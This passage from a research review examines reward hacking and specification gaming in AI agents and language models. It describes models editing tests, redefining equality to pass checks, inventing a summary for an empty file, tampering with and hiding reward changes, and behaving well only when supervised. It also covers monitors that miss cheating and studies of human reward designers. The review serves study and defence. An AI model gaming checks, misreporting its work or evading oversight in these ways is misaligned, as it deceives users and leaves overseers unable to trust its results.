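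Without dropout, the verifier's score on the medical questions kept rising and reached 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell. The figures below are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
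| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout, which leaves out some of the criteria, hardly changed the best score but slowed the decline. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when the team dropped about half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still, with a fall of 27.0 points, perhaps because the model was learning to game them.

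The coin toss between pay formulas relies on risk aversion, but dropout can't, and Yang, Guo and colleagues offer another explanation. Suppose one answer leads the others by ten points and each criterion has an even chance of being dropped. If the lead comes from a single criterion worth ten points, it becomes either ten or zero. If it comes from ten criteria worth one point each, it usually ends up between three and seven. The average is five in both cases, but the lead spread over ten criteria gives training a steadier signal. A trick that satisfies one criterion should therefore spread more slowly than a broad improvement.

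They present this as an intuition and haven't established it, but it fits another of their results. Dropping similar criteria together gave better results than dropping them independently, in both subjects and at every model size. When two criteria require nearly the same thing, dropping each independently with even odds removes both only a quarter of the time, so the trick usually still earns reward.

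The stronger judge still marked answers against criteria, so these results mainly show that dropout reduces verifier failure. They don't show whether people or judges without a rubric would prefer the answers. Each condition also had only one run. For the smallest model in medicine, dropping half the criteria gave no improvement.

### Rewriting the rubric as the model changes

Both remedies start from a rubric fixed before training, but a model may develop faults that the rubric's author didn't foresee. Some developers therefore revise rubrics during training. Rezaei and colleagues (2025) add criteria by comparing the model's current answers with reference answers. *Rubric Armor* points out that such methods respond only to behaviour that the model has already produced, so an exploit can earn rewards until somebody notices it.

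Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, let the model write its own new rubrics between rounds of training. The model searches for information about the question and turns what it finds into criteria. Three rounds gave good results with an 8-billion-parameter model, although scores on some tests dipped after the second round.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, the team deliberately kept training past the point where they recommend stopping. The model's score on research tasks fell from a high of 51.3 to 22.7 after the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. Mei and colleagues think the errors compounded because each round used already distorted rewards to train the model that would write the next rubric. They found an early warning sign in the share of rewards at or near either end of the scale, which rose from 5 to 20 per cent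 between the second and third rounds.

This is a harsh test of rewriting, because the agent set its own reward rule. An independent author might do better but would still need evidence other than the reward to decide what to change.

### Does detail itself cause the gaming?

None of these teams trained models on rubrics that differed only in how detailed they were and then measured gaming. Mei and colleagues came closest, with four training runs that used rubrics of different sizes.

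| Criteria per rubric | Research tasks | Expert knowledge and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

The paper reports that research scores improved steadily with rubric size, but the second row contradicts this. Models trained with the largest rubrics scored highest on research tasks, while those trained with the smallest scored highest on knowledge and reasoning. Broader rubrics may suit tasks that require wide coverage, but the differences are small and not in a consistent order. A lower test score could also mean either that the model gamed the rubric or that it learned less.

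The models' self-written rubrics became more specific between the first and second rounds. They still had about ten criteria, but the average criterion grew from 15 to 24 words, and the share of rubrics with numerical thresholds rose from 4 to 42 per cent. Over the same period, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on one reasoning test fell from 77.5 to 74.3. The score recovered to 78.0 in the third round, when the rubrics were almost as specific as in the second, so specificity can't fully explain the earlier drop. The content of the rubrics had also changed.

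A direct test would start with one long rubric per question and remove criteria at random to make shorter versions, which would stay the same throughout training. Copies of one model would train on 5, 10, 20 or 40 criteria with the same verifier, with several runs at each length. Judges without a rubric would compare the trained models' answers with those of the model before training, and a panel would check the verifier's marks. To test specificity, the researchers would keep the number of criteria fixed and write a vague and a precise version of each one. If answers got worse as the rubric grew while the verifier stayed equally accurate, that would be good evidence that the detail itself caused the decline.

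## Tests of AI models under changed rewards, instructions and scoring

The rubric experiments changed the reward or the verifier and then retrained the model. Researchers have also varied an agent's capability, its instructions and whether it may give up on a task. Many of these tests need no training, because the same model can attempt the same task hundreds of times with one thing changed. Clearer instructions usually reduced gaming, sometimes almost to zero, but the effect varied a lot across tasks and models.

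### Earlier work: stronger agents and faulty rewards

Until the early 2020s, most evidence of reward hacking was anecdotal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied it systematically by training agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards and measuring the true reward separately. The agents directed traffic, set COVID restrictions, gave insulin to a simulated patient or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. To make the agents more capable, Pan and colleagues enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

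In one traffic simulation, the agent drives a car that has to join a highway from a ramp, while a model of human driving controls the other cars. The designers wanted short commutes, but they used a seemingly similar proxy that rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while those with larger networks stopped on the ramp, so the cars on the highway didn't have to slow down.

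An invented example shows why this raises the proxy. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has 10 miles to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 50 miles an hour and arrive in 12 minutes. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 55 and arrive in about 11 minutes. The average speed of all 21 cars rises to 52.4 miles an hour. But once the stopped car has waited for an hour, the average commute is over 13 minutes and still rising.

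| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | – |
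| COVID | No weight on political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of the game score | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

In the four sudden cases, the proxy reward jumped at a certain network size and the true reward dropped sharply. A developer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Checking that the two rewards rose and fell together would not have helped much either, because they were still positively correlated in most cases. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect faulty agents by comparing them with a trusted one, but every method did poorly on at least one task.

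Of the nine proxies, four measured the right things with the wrong weights. Only one of these led to a drop, compared with four of the other five. This suggests that measuring the wrong thing is worse than weighting the right things badly, but nine handmade cases are too few to be sure. The count also depends on how the agent becomes more capable. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew but did when the agent trained for longer.

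Whether the larger networks failed in the insulin case depends on whose objective counts. They reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they considered a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger networks.

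Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an experiment with language models that comes close to a test Pan and colleagues didn't run, in which an agent that has learned to game is corrected and then tested again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a model on a series of tasks that each rewarded a more serious kind of cheating. In the first, the model gained by echoing the user's political views, a form of sycophancy. In a later task, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. In a final test, it could rewrite the part of a version of its own code that calculated its reward, though it had never been trained to do this.

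The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent) and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. Anthropic then trained the first model not to be sycophantic, as a developer who noticed the sycophancy probably would. Tampering became much rarer but was still significantly more common than in the model trained only to be helpful. Adding general harmlessness training made no significant difference.

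Correcting the first bad behaviour someone notices may therefore not fully undo what the model learned along with it. This isn't displacement, because nobody had closed the final exploit or given the model a new reason to use it. The conditions were also artificial. The tasks deliberately rewarded dishonesty, and the model had a hidden scratchpad for planning and information showing that it was in training. Anthropic made no claim about how often the models then in public use would behave this way.

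### What agents did after designers repaired a reward

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Some describe how an agent behaved before and after the developers fixed a flaw.

In an experiment from 2020, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The playground had no edges at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers enclosed the playground and penalised agents for leaving it, which stopped this. The teams then learned to barricade rooms and climb over walls with ramps, as the researchers had hoped.

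But the agents also found faults in the simulated physics. Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" on them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the playground at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This exploit was possible only because the repair had added walls to the playground. The box surfing wasn't connected with the repair, and may have been a fault that agents would find once the game lasted long enough.

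In the computer game StarCraft II, agents earned a reward for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. Instead of winning the battle, the agents let the shields recover and then shot at them again. In another exploit, agents ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite well for them. Dharna and colleagues say that the second exploit came after the designers had fixed the first. But Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, remembers it from early experiments that didn't use the detailed damage reward. If he is right, the second exploit wasn't a response to the fix.

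Some repairs worked. A programmer training an agent to play Pokémon Red rewarded it for seeing new screens, so that it would explore. The agent left the first building and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where the moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different screens. The programmer raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The designers of the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera kept the reward rule the same and added visual cues that helped the human judges estimate depth.

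In both cases, the designers had watched the agent, knew exactly how it was earning its reward, and had only one exploit to deal with. Dharna and colleagues chose surprising accounts, which tends to leave out repairs that simply worked, so the collection can't show how often repairs succeed.

### Eight settings for language models

Language models can read instructions, unlike agents in a game, so developers can also tell them what they want. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. Five of them don't involve coding.

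| Setting | What counts as gaming |
| --- | --- |
| Customer service | Giving angry customers the link to a rating page less often than friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a different kind of assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice with scores | Choosing a wrong answer after reading that it will score highly |
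| Multiple choice with actions | Choosing an unethical action that earns a high reward |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer for a task whose file is empty |
| Easy programming | Passing every test, including one that expects the wrong result |
| Hard programming | The same, with harder problems |

In the data-entry setting, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. A short program, which the model can read, will check only that each file has an entry of 200 to 500 characters. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

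Every model gamed the reward rules at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Average rates were highest in easy programming, sales, and multiple choice with scores. Most of these models now have successors, so the ranking is probably out of date.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested four open models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through problems. The rate of gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent, so a model that had gamed in 10 per cent of trials would now do so in 13 to 27 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because this kind of training includes a lot of coding.

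Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, because before the training some models couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to game them. The companies that trained the models may also have rewarded exploits by accident, but outside researchers can't check whether they did. Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models the team compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

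The team then changed the instructions. In the settings with an impossible task, they told the model what to do if it couldn't complete the task, such as leaving out the entry for an empty file. This cut the rate of gaming in data entry to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model, but it worked less well in programming. Across the three settings, the new instructions greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but had little effect on the others or even slightly increased their gaming.

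The second change, forbidding the particular exploit, reduced average gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had gamed little to begin with. The rate fell almost to zero in sales but much less in programming.

The original sales instructions help explain why forbidding the exploit worked so well there. They told the model that reaching the quota was its "top priority", but only to "avoid" discounts above 10 per cent. The model needed another $45,000 by the end of the day and had one valid sale, worth about $30,000. It could meet the quota by recording a sale with a discount above 10 per cent. A model that did this might have been exploiting the quota or following the stronger of two conflicting instructions. The stricter version said never to give such a discount "under any circumstances", which both named the exploit and removed the conflict.

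Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers rarely know every possible exploit in advance, so they couldn't write such specific prohibitions for most real tasks. More general instructions may be less effective. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with built-in exploits. Telling the models to be law-abiding reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Models that could remember earlier games tended to keep using an exploit once they had started.

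### Tests that contradict the instructions

Proving that a model has gamed a task is often hard, because an odd solution may be an honest one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They instructed the models to follow the description, so any model whose program passed every test must have disobeyed that instruction.

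Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. A few redefined "equal" so that every comparison returned true, or counted how many times a test had called the program so that the program could give a different answer the second time.

Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on short programming problems. The loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, though no program could do both. The second left out the instruction to pass the tests. The third told the model to point out faulty tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing them. The strictest told it to stop and explain any fault in the tests instead of fitting its code to them.

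Under both of the looser versions of the instructions, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The impossible demand to pass every test can't be the main reason they cheated, because they cheated about as often without it. Under the strictest version, the rates fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. The wording made no significant difference to how well models did on the original, solvable problems.

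The effect was much smaller on tasks that involved repairing large pieces of software.

| Change | Model | Kind of task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter wording | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter wording | GPT-5 | Large software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording | Claude Opus 4.1 | Large software projects | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5 | Large software projects | 54% | 9% |
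| A way to stop and ask for human help | o3 | Large software projects | 49% | 12% |

The strict wording told models to stop if they found a faulty test, but the system still required a fixed number of turns and kept reporting that their programs had failed. The instruction worked much better for GPT-5 and o3 once they could end the task by sending a message, which they mostly did. This change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

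Large projects may also give a model more ways to justify a wrong solution. In one case, the task was to stop a program from using outdated settings, but the altered test still expected them. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the outdated behaviour and called this "backward compatibility". A second model, which was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation.

Zhong and colleagues also restricted access to the tests. Hiding them reduced cheating almost to zero but made models worse at the original tasks. Read-only access preserved performance but prevented only one cheating method, editing the tests. In the tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of the cases in which they cheated, so read-only access was particularly effective against Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in at least 14 per cent of their cases, so they could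 still cheat in other ways.

When models could submit several attempts and see which tests had failed, they solved 83 per cent of the original tasks instead of 80 per cent, but their average rate of cheating on contradictory tests also rose, from 33 to 38 per cent.

It isn't clear whether models cheat more on harder tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, they cheated more on altered versions of originally easy tasks, while in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* most models hacked more as the games became harder. Models may hack more in harder games because they are less likely to win honestly and so gain more from an exploit. In *ImpossibleBench*, the chance of honest success is zero however easy the original task was, so a harder task only gives the model more code to understand before it can cheat.

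### Stating the goal, or training on the proxy

In a simple enough world, researchers can calculate both the reward a model receives and the reward the designer intended. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text for language models. The instructions listed the possible moves but didn't mention the goal or the rewards.

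In the boat-race puzzle, the model is meant to go round a track and earns points for crossing arrow squares in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping onto an arrow, off it and back on. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, completed laps. The table also includes Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a related model that reasons less before it answers.

| Model | Reward received | True reward |
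| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 Instruct, with instructions to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |

The model that went round the track also received the most reward, so stepping back and forth wasn't a good way to raise the proxy. Without a stated goal, Qwen3 Instruct scored badly on both measures. These results look more like confusion about the task than successful gaming.

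Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions aren't the main problem, because Qwen3 Thinking did better without a stated goal than Qwen3 Instruct did with one. But that comparison is between two different models. Stating the goal raised Qwen3 Instruct's true reward by 31 points, a large improvement for such a small change.

They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the reward from the puzzle. Before training, the models did badly on both measures. Afterwards, the two largest received about 22 points in the boat race but almost no true reward, because they too had learned to step back and forth. They could probably have received at least as many points by completing laps, as Qwen3 Thinking had.

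The smaller models never completed a lap during training, so the training method had nothing better to reinforce than the back-and-forth stepping. A reward given only for whole laps might not have helped, because a model that never completes a lap would never receive it. In a similar puzzle, instructions to explore delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Giving the model a longer record of its own moves didn't help.

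### What else a model learns from an exploit

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on exploitable rewards can make it more likely to sabotage code or human oversight, or to pretend to share its developers' aims. This evidence includes *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study that Anthropic researchers published in November 2025. Mild gaming also led to occasional tampering in Anthropic's earlier experiment.

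*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses two methods from the Anthropic study to introduce a model to the exploits. In one, the model's instructions describe how the exploits work. In the other, the model reads documents about the testing software earlier in training. A lenient program then decides the reward, while a stricter one checks which solutions really work but has no effect on training.

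Developers may be able to keep the same reward but limit what else the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions ask for or permit the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues reported in 2025 that bringing out a trait in this way during training can suppress it later. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to use an exploit can earn the reward without disregarding its instructions, so training reinforces the exploit but not a general habit of disobedience.

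However, the exploit still earns reward, so this limits the side effects of a faulty rule without fixing the rule. The model might also learn to behave badly only when its instructions resemble those in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary instructions would think it was safe.

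Another approach is to train the model to have good values first. Researchers tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). They trained versions of the model to follow written rules or values, then rewarded them for hacking programming tasks. The earlier training didn't prevent the models from hacking *ImpossibleBench* tasks they hadn't trained on.

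### How the evaluator counts cheating

How much gaming an evaluator finds depends partly on the evaluator's own scoring rule. In one of the gridworld puzzles, the model can take a short route through a forbidden square or a longer, safe one. It loses points for the short route only if a supervisor is present, but the true reward includes the penalty either way. Çağatan and Zhao treat the gap between the reward the model receives and the true reward as a sign of reward hacking.

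As an invented example, suppose the short route is worth 40 points, the long route is worth 36, the penalty is 30, and the supervisor is present half the time.

| What the model does | Reward received | True reward | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the short route | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Takes the short route only when nobody is watching | 38 | 23 | 15 |
| Always takes the long route | 36 | 36 | 0 |

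The two models have the same gap in scores, even though the first may not have noticed the supervisor and the second behaves well only under supervision. Before training on the puzzles, all four large models that Çağatan and Zhao tested preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gap in their scores isn't evidence that they were taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

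After training, the 7-billion-parameter model received about 25 points in its two successful runs, with a true reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model received about 40 points, with a true reward of about 25. The larger model came so close to the maximum reward that it almost certainly avoided the penalty when the supervisor was present. It had probably learned to behave differently when nobody was watching, although its true reward was also higher than the smaller model's.

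A model can also score well by mistake. In a puzzle about whether a model avoids being switched off, Qwen3 Thinking had an excellent true reward, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off square for an object to collect and walked into it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' scoring has a different weakness. In the customer-service and email settings, they subtract one rate from another and count any negative result as zero, which biases the gaming scores upwards. If a model withholds the rating link from 10 per cent of angry customers and 10 per cent of friendly ones, a sample might by chance show 12 and 9 per cent, which counts as 3 per cent gaming, or 9 and 12 per cent, which counts as none. The average over many samples is therefore above zero even though the model treats both groups the same. The bias is small with enough trials.

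Cheating also affects tests of what a model can do. Zhong and colleagues recount that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found models tampering with the function that measures time to trick a scoring program. If a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 20, its score will be 80% instead of 50% if the scoring program accepts the cheated tasks.

| How the evaluator treats the 30 cheated tasks | Success rate |
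| --- | --- |
| Counts them as successes | 80% |
| Leaves them out | 71% |
| Counts them as failures | 50% |

Counting tasks on which the model cheated as passes measures how often it can satisfy the test, while counting them as failures measures how often it completes tasks without cheating. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

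The evaluator also has to find the cheating. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, language models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on large software projects. If a monitor caught 15 of the 30 cheated tasks in the example and the evaluator counted those as failures, the model's success rate would appear to be 65 per cent. Penalising a model during training for the cheating a monitor catches can teach the model to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

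## Workshops and design studies: people write, attack and revise a reward rule

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the reward rules and watched how agents responded. Other studies look at the people who write and revise the rules. They are small, but they suggest that even specialists often reward the wrong behaviour, and that many rounds of revision may not fix the problem.

### A classroom exercise

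*Week 6*, a session guide from an AI safety course, plans a 90-minute meeting on reward misspecification. Introductions and questions about the reading take half an hour. The next 20 minutes are for an exercise in thinking like a "reward maximizer":

1. The facilitator explains Goodhart's law and answers questions (five minutes).
2. Participants list examples from human society, giving a goal, its measure and the problem the measure creates (three minutes). In one example, a school wants lasting knowledge but measures it with a two-hour exam, so students cram and then forget.
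3. Participants list examples from machine learning, propose an improvement to each reward, and ask what new problems it could bring (three minutes).
4. The group discusses the examples (four minutes).

The guide's machine-learning example is the boat that circles for points instead of finishing the race. The guide suggests rewarding the boat for crossing the finish line and leaves participants to find the new problems.

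Rewarding the boat for crossing the finish line has several problems. The boat could cross the line, turn round and cross it again. If the designer rewards only one crossing, a slow boat gets as much reward as a fast one. A boat that never finishes would also never get the reward, as in the gridworld version of the race.

Participants have only a few minutes to think of these problems, and nobody trains a boat to see which ones occur. The guide is a blank template and reports no outcomes, so it can't show whether the exercise helps people write better rules.

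### Manheim's design process

Manheim proposes a slower process for people who design metrics in workplaces, schools or government:

1. Work out how the system operates, what causes what, and whom the metric will affect.
2. Identify the immediate and longer-term goals.
3. Decide which properties matter most, such as low cost, quick feedback, simplicity, fairness and resistance to manipulation.
4. List possible measures and what each one misses.
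5. Plan how to use the measures and look for likely failures.
6. Set a date to review the metric, and decide what would trigger an earlier review.

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a metric before introducing it, which means imagining how people could exploit it. But he warns against closing every loophole with another requirement. If a school measures the hours teachers spend in class, they may spend less time planning lessons. The school could require fixed hours for planning and for every other useful activity, but even if nobody gamed these requirements, teachers could no longer choose what would help their own pupils most.

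Manheim also describes several ways to make a metric harder to game, each with drawbacks.

| Strategy | How it limits gaming | Drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | People can't aim at a measure they don't know | People must already understand the goal, and they may work out the measure from their rewards |
| Randomisation | Exploiting any one measure pays less on average | The weights may not match what matters, and the result can seem unfair |
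| Diversification | Each measure determines only part of the reward | The rule is more complicated, and each new measure may need its own protection |
| Specification after the fact | The principal can discard a measure that people have gamed | Feedback comes late, and the principal can show favouritism |

Secrecy works best when the principal uses a measure once and then replaces it, as examiners do with test questions. Choosing measures after the fact is fairer if the principal announces a list of them in advance and lets an uninvolved third party drop some or change their weights once the results are in.

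Adding different measures to a rule helps most when the rule leaves out something important. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, even a crude measure of time spent on art gives the school a reason to keep teaching it. But testing more subjects doesn't help prevent cheating if pupils can cheat on all the tests in the same way.

Manheim supports this advice with examples and other people's research, but he doesn't test the process as a whole. The theory of opacity suggests that randomisation will do little to get an agent to balance its efforts unless it is averse to risk.

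Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, offer similar advice to non-experts who design rewards for AI systems. They recommend combining proxies that an agent can't game all at once without doing roughly what the designer wants. They also tell designers to ask why each objective matters. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to avoid traffic probably wants to save time, so rewarding short travel times makes more sense than rewarding quiet roads.

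Shi and Knox propose setting the weights by having a program ask the designer to choose between imaginary outcomes. Suppose a designer values a minute of travel at somewhere between $0 and $2. The designer's choice between a trip that is ten minutes shorter and one that is $10 cheaper shows whether the value is above or below $1. Five questions like this narrow the range to about 6 cents. But precise weights don't help if the designer has left out an important outcome, such as noise. Shi and Knox describe the process and its mathematics but don't test it on designers.

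### Rules that suit only one learning program

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 specialists in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In this method, the designer writes a reward, trains an agent on it, looks at the result and revises the reward. The researchers also studied the method's risks in a simple game.

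The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is for the agent to be free of hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward rule assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

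Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of this rule and ranked the versions by the agents' true scores. They then changed one setting of the learning program, such as how much the agent valued later rewards, and ranked the versions again. The correlations between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.07, two versions picked at random would be in the same order in both rankings only about 54 per cent of the time, ignoring ties.

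Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Across four algorithms and 107 rules that specialists wrote, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one rule, agents spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over all of training under one algorithm and 107 under another. The gap was smaller in 30 further runs but still too large to be due to chance.

If a designer revises a rule until it works with one learning program, it may work badly with another, a problem Booth and colleagues call overfitting. This isn't necessarily gaming, because an agent with a low score may have failed to learn. Still, a successful test of a revised rule with one agent may be weak evidence of what a different agent would do.

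### How well specialists write rewards

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people from four American research universities to design a reward for the same game. Most were doctoral students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. In a one-hour session, they chose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

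Of the 30 final rules, 25 rewarded the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of the specialists submitted a rule that failed in at least one layout, although each rule was only four numbers long.

One participant's rule gave the agent −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. The figures below come from a simplified calculation of these rewards, which assumes that the agent starts at the water, becomes thirsty after exactly ten steps and then walks back.

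| | Water 3 steps from food | Water 9 steps from food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the round trip | 13 steps | 19 steps |
| Steps without hunger | 7 | 1 |
| Reward for the round trip | 8.35 | 5.05 |
| Reward for staying at the water instead | 6.5 | 9.5 |

When the food is far away, the agent earns more reward by staying at the water and never eating. This participant had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would cause this problem, but still submitted a rule that included such a reward.

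Most participants (83 per cent) rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. But a learning program adds up rewards over time, so a long mediocre situation can be worth more than a brief good one. Only 30 per cent mentioned this. Chance may also have hidden the problem, because the game picked new corners for the food and water at random each time a participant trained an agent. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing them in opposite corners.

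Participants tried an average of 4.1 rules each. Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68 per cent) had overfitted their final rule, meaning that one of their earlier rules had done much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is easy to fail, because a final rule that was best with two of the algorithms but much worse than an earlier rule with the third still counts as overfitted. All participants could design their rules however they liked, so the study can't show whether a more structured process would have led to fewer mistakes.

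### Giving designers better feedback

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same game to test a possible remedy, a score for how closely a rule's rankings match an expert's preferences. In their example, a rule for a self-driving car gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is worth 4 points on average, so the rule ranks this gamble above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. If the rule's ranking matches the person's in the other five of the six possible comparisons, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

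Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rules. They picked the better rule 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent with it. Without the score, more than half did no better than chance. However, the researchers had calculated the "expert's" preferences from the true objective, so the score gave participants part of the answer. A real expert's preferences might be less reliable.

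Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could check whether their weights agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of landings, but only six saw an overall score for this agreement. Agents trained with these six people's final weights touched down on the landing pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained with the other five people's weights.

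The five people's average of 20 per cent, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, is possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. This group revised their weights an average of 50 times, but they couldn't train an agent between revisions, so they had less information than designers usually do.

Language models can now revise reward rules too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent and uses the results to improve the reward. Later rounds of revision helped less, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. Of 67 trained policies for a simulated humanoid robot, nine earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of the results and rated all nine unnatural.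 In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm hard enough to cause severe pain.

The raters agreed much less about whether behaviour was natural than about whether the robot had completed the task, so an unnatural gait may not always be a failure. The painful scratching clearly was a failure, but it was hard to see on video, so anyone judging a revised rule needs to be able to observe the outcomes that matter.

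### A proposed experiment

None of these studies compared people working under a detailed rule with people working under a simpler one. The proposed protocol below would turn the classroom exercise into such a test.

The task is proofreading. Each text contains 20 deliberate errors. The study has three roles:

- **The rule-writer** wants a clean text but sees only the agents' reports of what they corrected.
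- **The agent** corrects the text, reports the corrections and receives pay under the rule.
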